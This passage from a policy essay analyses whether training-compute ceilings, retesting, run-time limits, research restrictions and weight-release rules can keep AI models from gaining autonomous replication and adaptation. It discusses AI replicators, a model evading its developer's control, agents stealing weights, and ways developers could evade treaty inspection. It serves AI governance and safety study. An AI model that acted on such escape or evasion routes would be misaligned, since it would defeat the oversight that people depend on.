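*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimated higher figures. For each score, it fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The training compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold a year in an average weighted by the author's judgement.

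| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range | Years to gain a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) | 3.5 | not given | 1.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9 | 3–40 | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, all training | 10 | 2–50 | 1.0 |
| MIRI's expectation for the following year | 20 | 2–200 | 0.8 |

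MIRI measured "catch-up" progress, meaning progress toward a level that some model has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because followers can train on a leader's outputs. Under an effective worldwide ceiling, the fast rate would last only until capped models caught up with the strongest existing ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also thought the rate was an overestimate. For instance, developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and models that reason at length get some of their scores from run-time compute.

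This calculation can count the same gain twice. Ho's factor of 6 already includes some of the benefit of fine-tuning and reasoning training, because the benchmark scores come from finished models, and MIRI includes that benefit explicitly. If we multiplied the 6 by a g of 3, we would get 18 a year, and the gains would cover a remaining factor of 10 in 0.8 years. If the 3 is already part of the 6, they would take 1.3 years.

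We can avoid this by deciding which model the question is about. For weights that already exist, better pretraining is irrelevant and only G and g matter. For a model that someone will train later, a single yearly factor can cover everything done before release, and g should then include only what people add afterward, such as a new scaffold.

### Could the gains run out?

Some of the recent progress may have been a one-time catch-up. Until a few years ago nobody had trained large models to reason at length or work with tools, so the first serious attempts were likely to help a lot. Reinforcement learning also started as such a small share of training compute that developers could multiply it many times without adding much to the total. Once it makes up a large share, further increases take as much compute as more pretraining, and a ceiling that counts all training will limit them.

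Lifland and colleagues think it is practically impossible to raise GPT-2 to GPT-4's level at competitive programming through improvements made after training. That seems right, but by their figures it shows only that GPT-2's possible gain is less than 10,000-fold. To protect a ceiling with an M of 100, the limit on gains would have to be a hundred times lower. METR's 2024 results also seemed to suggest that the easy gains were over, but reasoning training arrived shortly afterwards.

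A different reply is that progress in methods depends on large training runs. Josephson and his colleagues reviewed past advances and found that the most important ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate, because small versions did not show their value. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most efficiency gains in pretraining grow with the size of the run. Gains that were the same size at every scale totaled less than a factor of 10.

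The Transformer, the design behind current language models, is the main example of an improvement that helps more at larger scale. In experiments described by Epoch AI, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, part of the measured yearly improvement came from developers building larger models, and would end once a ceiling stopped them. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the trend to 10^23. Epoch AI thinks better data also explains much of the progress, and notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

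A ceiling on each run also doesn't limit a developer's total compute. A company with a large data centre could make hundreds of runs just below the limit and compare them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* finds that, even with total compute fixed, scarcity would slow research but workarounds are plausible, because better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives developers one more reason to look for such methods. A ban on larger runs would give them a much stronger reason than a threshold that only adds paperwork, because efficiency would be almost the only way left to build a better model.

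The need for large experiments therefore protects a ceiling best against new pretraining methods. It does little against better scaffolds, because searching for them requires no training.

### Is a temporary ceiling worth having?

A ceiling that eventually fails may still delay ARA. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and estimated that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year if training compute were held fixed. So a ceiling at the level of today's largest runs would cut the speed of progress roughly in half, if research on methods continued as before.

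To turn this into years, suppose again that a factor of 10 remains. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and Ho's central estimate for methods is sixfold.

| Situation | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to gain a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 24× | 0.7 |
| Ceiling, methods improve as before | 6× | 1.3 |
| Ceiling, methods improve more slowly | 3× | 2.1 |
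| Ceiling, methods improve much more slowly | 1.5× | 5.7 |

The ceiling produces a delay of about seven months in one case and five years in another. The difference depends entirely on how much the ceiling slows research on methods, which the previous arguments leave open. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* supports the optimistic case, because halving the growth of compute in its model also halves the growth of agents' time horizons. But that model covers a slowdown in compute generally, and a ceiling on single runs would leave developers free to buy more chips.

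Those chips are also a drawback of waiting. Heim and Koessler cite a trend in which the computation that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Over 5.7 years it would grow more than sixfold, so if a capped model became capable of ARA after that delay, its copies would be much cheaper to run than those of an equally capable model today. A delay helps most if people use it to make replication harder, for example by securing the devices and accounts that an agent would need.

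A ceiling also keeps systems built from a model weaker than they would otherwise be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that without such a limit, 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. Each of these models could be fine-tuned or used to train smaller ones. The ceiling would still help after capped models became capable of ARA, because models with abilities beyond that level can do more damage.

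### Models that are already public

A ceiling applies to future training runs, and governments can't recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. How far such a model is from autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) depends on the compute its developer actually used, which may be far above the ceiling.

Suppose governments had agreed on a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in July 2024, and a plain model needed 10^26 for ARA. A new model trained at the ceiling would have needed 100 times more compute to reach that level. Llama 3.1 405B, released that month, would have needed only 2.6 times more, so a G of 10 would have put it past the level immediately. None of the replication tests described earlier shows anything like this. Perhaps ARA needs much more than 10^26, or the model gains less than a factor of 10 on the relevant tasks, or nobody has tried hard enough with a model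 whose weights take up 810 gigabytes.

The developer of a closed model can stop offering it, or stop fine-tuning it for customers, if a new technique makes it dangerous. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or stop others from fine-tuning it, so people can try every later technique on it. Ord argues that this danger is limited if the gains come mainly from run-time compute, because each user has to pay for them, which makes open weights less useful to everyone, including criminals. This limit doesn't apply to fine-tuned weights and scaffolds, which one person can make and others can copy for free.

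For released models, when a ceiling takes effect therefore matters more than how strict it is. If governments take two years to agree on one, developers can keep publishing open-weight models during that time, and a stricter ceiling won't remove them.

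## Which further rules would cover capability gained after training?

In its CoderForge project, Together AI trained Qwen3-32B to imitate a larger model's successful software repairs. The training took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP and raised Qwen3-32B's single-attempt score from 23% to 59%. The run was much too small to trigger California's AI law or the EU's rule on modified models. Even a draft treaty with far stricter limits would have allowed it without inspection.

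Besides counting later training toward a compute ceiling, governments could lower the ceiling, test models repeatedly, or restrict run-time compute, research and the release of weights. These rules would cover different capability gains, and some would be much harder to enforce than others.

### Counting later training

California's law, SB 53, puts duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer that pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists a risk close to ARA, a model evading the control of its developer or user,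 among the catastrophic risks the law covers. But probably none of the open-weight models in the replication tests reaches 10^26 operations.

Under EU guidelines from 2025, people who modify someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This leaves out most fine-tuning, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3-32B on about 36 trillion tokens, more than the 15 trillion in the earlier estimate, so pretraining took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 590 times what Together AI used.

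Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a fixed threshold instead. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives this threshold as a third of 10^25 FLOP for models that the EU considers a systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Even the lower threshold is eight times the compute of Together AI's run. Several groups could also modify a model in turn. If four groups each added 30% of the original compute, they would more than double the total, though none would have used a third.

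The test doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training always counts as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Outsiders who meet it mostly have to document only their own changes. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, they must meet all the safety duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

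Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on technical governance at MIRI, proposed much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Its limits would apply to the same models, though preventing ARA is not its purpose.

| Limit in the draft | FLOP | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips | What happens above it |
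|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 10^22 | 7.3 days | The developer needs approval |
| Post-training | 10^23 | about 73 days | Further training of a finished model is illegal |
| All training | 10^24 | 2 years | The run is illegal |

The separate post-training limit is mainly for models that predate the treaty. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP of training compute by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall models with public weights, but think inspectors could prevent large modifications to them.

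To make this enforceable, the draft requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Inspectors could visit it, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun declared work to see whether the results match. For a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show them the code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

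Together AI's run would take about three days on 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Nobody would have to report it, and inspectors would probably not find it. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, but think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They argue that small runs pose little risk because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have seemed harmless so far. That argument is good for models trained from scratch but much weaker for fine-tuning, where the same 10^22 FLOP can improve a model that was already trained with a hundred times as much compute.

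Inspectors would also have to distinguish reinforcement learning from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would let people run existing models but not train large ones with 2025 methods. A developer might get around this by generating attempts on the slowly connected chips and updating the weights elsewhere.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, needs a different way of counting compute. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes adding the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's. Under this rule, the 4-billion-parameter model that learned from Qwen3-Coder-480B would exceed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Its own training took about 9 × 10^23 if Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for it too, and the larger model's training probably took more than 10^24 alone. But the inspector has to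 know where the training data came from, and a developer can easily download another model's saved outputs without disclosing it.

### A lower ceiling

A ceiling with a safety margin works against every kind of gain, including gains from scaffolds, because it keeps the starting model weaker. The difficulty is choosing the margin. Suppose again that a plain model would need 10^26 FLOP for ARA, and that regulators want to allow for one more technique as useful as reasoning training. Epoch AI's central estimate of that gain was 10, so the ceiling would have to be

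10^26 / 10 = 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate ranged from 1 to 100, and a cautious regulator who used 100 would set the ceiling at 10^24. Either ceiling covers only a single improvement. If a model's weights may stay in circulation for five years, the margin also has to cover further gains over that time. The table uses the two illustrative growth rates from the previous section.

| Initial gain | Ceiling with no further gains | Gains grow by half each year | Gains triple each year |
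|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 100 | 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

The highest of these six ceilings would allow Llama 3.1 70B. The lowest would forbid even Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained with about 175 times the permitted compute. Epoch AI measured the gain on exam-like questions, so the gain in replication may be quite different. Such a margin is better than none, but present evidence isn't enough to determine which ceiling is right.

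Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a buffer for better methods. That limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-weight model of the time. They point out that earlier treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, for example, required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

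Their draft also lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Aguirre would likewise let an international agency lower the cap as methods improve.

Lowering a ceiling restricts new models but not those that developers trained legally under the old one. The initial margin therefore has to cover later gains on existing weights, while the reductions account for better pretraining. Developers who know a reduction is coming also have a reason to train their largest models before it.

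Enforcement gets harder as the ceiling falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability drops threefold each year. To keep the same control over capabilities, inspectors would have to look for clusters a third as large each year. After three years, the limit of 16 H100s would become

16 / 3^3 ≈ 0.6 of one chip.

Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try.

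### Testing models again

Tests can detect a capability gain without measuring the compute that produced it. METR published an example protocol for these tests in 2024. Evaluators first improve the agent on a set of practice tasks by fine-tuning the model, changing its prompts and building a better scaffold. They should continue until another team could no longer make quick and predictable improvements. They then run the agent on separate tasks, with a computing budget of at least twice what the human labour for each task would cost. They also read the records of failed runs to check whether the scaffold or a faulty task caused the failure.

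METR groups the tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one below. Adding up the average success rates at all levels gives a number L, and the score in hours is

H = 4^L / 60.

Suppose an agent succeeds on all of the shortest tasks and on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels. L is then 3.34 and H is about 1.7 hours. If a better scaffold later raises the last two rates to 80% and 40%, H becomes about 3.9 hours. The model would then fail a test with a two-hour limit that it had previously passed, although its weights are the same.

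The protocol therefore adjusts the score for what might happen after the test, such as several more months of elicitation. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, the adjustment should include fine-tuning other people might do. METR thought a score below one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely, but described this as a very conservative bound.

An adjustment is only a forecast, so evaluators also need to test again. Early versions of Anthropic's policy set safeguards for different levels of capability and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which introduced regular Risk Reports. These appear every three to six months and cover a model's capabilities, the threats it might pose and the safeguards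 against them, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*.

Outside experts review the reports under certain conditions. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Regular reports help track improvements in elicitation only if they include new tests with the best current scaffolds, because a company that repeats old scores isn't measuring how much its model has gained.

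A fixed testing schedule can also miss sudden improvements, such as those from new scaffolds on puzzle games, so a treaty might require an extra test whenever someone gets a much better result from existing weights. The technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues could run such tests on any model trained within the limits, watch for new prompting methods that make old models more capable, and lower the limits in response.

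Compliance is fairly easy to check if independent evaluators can run the actual model, though they may fail to elicit some of its abilities. If the model's weights are public, evaluators can use a bad result to warn the people who defend computers and bank accounts, but it is too late to withdraw the model.

### Limits on run-time compute

Aguirre would limit the computation used to run an AI system to 10^20 operations per second, alongside a training cap of 10^27 FLOP. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, so his limit equals the speed of roughly 100,000 of them. The limit is meant to prevent superintelligence and would hardly affect ARA, since the botnet Anthropic used to illustrate a swarm of replicators had the combined speed of about 40 H100s.

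A limit low enough to stop a replicator would also affect much ordinary use. A run of 100 million tokens on Llama 3.1 70B takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Two H100s could do that much arithmetic in two hours at full speed, although real agents run much more slowly. Many businesses that have nothing to do with replication use more than two chips.

Aguirre would enforce his limit by requiring chips in clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more to report their activity and regularly request permission to continue. He thinks software updates could add many of the necessary controls to existing chips, though lasting solutions would require new hardware. Scher and colleagues are less confident in controls on current chips because the chips' owners could probably bypass them. Citing an earlier estimate, they expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on on-site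 inspectors.

They also consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous, so their draft mostly doesn't restrict the use of existing models. Neither system would reach an agent on hacked television boxes or on a few chips in an office. Run-time limits might be more useful at companies that rent out large clusters, but those companies would still have to tell a replicator from a legitimate customer.

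### Restricting research and software

The draft treaty would also restrict research into making general-purpose models more capable or more efficient to train. Scher and colleagues think such restrictions are normally a bad idea but see no alternative here, since AI would otherwise keep improving under any compute limit. They are especially worried about sudden advances. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A method that made much better use of fine-tuning or run-time compute could arrive just as suddenly.

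An international office would decide which research to ban and which to monitor, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved methods. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Governments would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. This might work for new pretraining methods because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, by Scher and colleagues' estimate.

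Scaffolds are a much harder case. The same authors estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and many of them could write a scaffold on a home computer. Agents can now improve scaffolds too, and in those cases inspectors would have no researcher to interview.

It isn't clear how far the draft applies to scaffolds. Its commentary lists the algorithms used to run models among the methods governments would have to restrict. But its definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques that don't change the weights, such as prompting, and the draft permits research on specific applications. A scaffold for managing a company's servers would probably be legal, even though a replicator could use it to keep its own server running.

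Critics can fairly object that a scaffold is ordinary software. People can copy it in seconds, nearly all of its uses are lawful, and the code for checking a result or restarting a crashed program is the same whoever runs it. A ban on the useful parts would also cover much of modern programming.

Scher and colleagues respond to such objections by arguing that if the ceiling is low enough, capped models should remain safe even with good scaffolds, and that repeated tests would show when this was no longer true. They also expect legal restrictions to slow research, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They cite as a precedent the United States' treatment of cryptography as a military technology until 1996, but acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt such a rule, not that it will work.

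The first answer is more convincing, but it relies on the ceiling and the tests instead of on controlling scaffolds. The second applies better to professional researchers than to anonymous hobbyists, who don't need funding or publications. Neither gives a practical way to stop people from sharing a good scaffold.

The proposed controls would let a government track researchers and monitor chips, and it could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate far more power in the hands of a few people. This defence is weaker if the controls are meant only to prevent ARA.

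### Restricting the release of weights

If developers had to keep new weights private, an agent would have to steal them before it could copy itself, which the models in AISI's tests struggled to do. The developer could also control fine-tuning and withdraw the model if it became dangerous.

The rule would not limit scaffolds or run-time compute, or affect weights that are already public. Regulators can easily spot a model published on a well-known website, but not a private copy. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3.5-9B takes up 18 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick, so one leak could undo years of control.

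But keeping weights private would make it harder for independent researchers to study models, require companies to send their data to a developer, and give a few developers more control over who can use AI. A less restrictive rule would allow release if a model passed a sufficiently demanding test, such as the worst-case fine-tuning that OpenAI tried before it published gpt-oss.

The safety margin should be larger for releasing weights than for a model that stays on a company's servers. If evaluators test the hosted model every six months and the company withdraws it when it fails, the margin has to cover only six months of new gains. This margin is a factor of 1.2 if gains grow by half each year and 1.7 if they triple. For weights that people will use for five years, the factors are 7.6 and 243.
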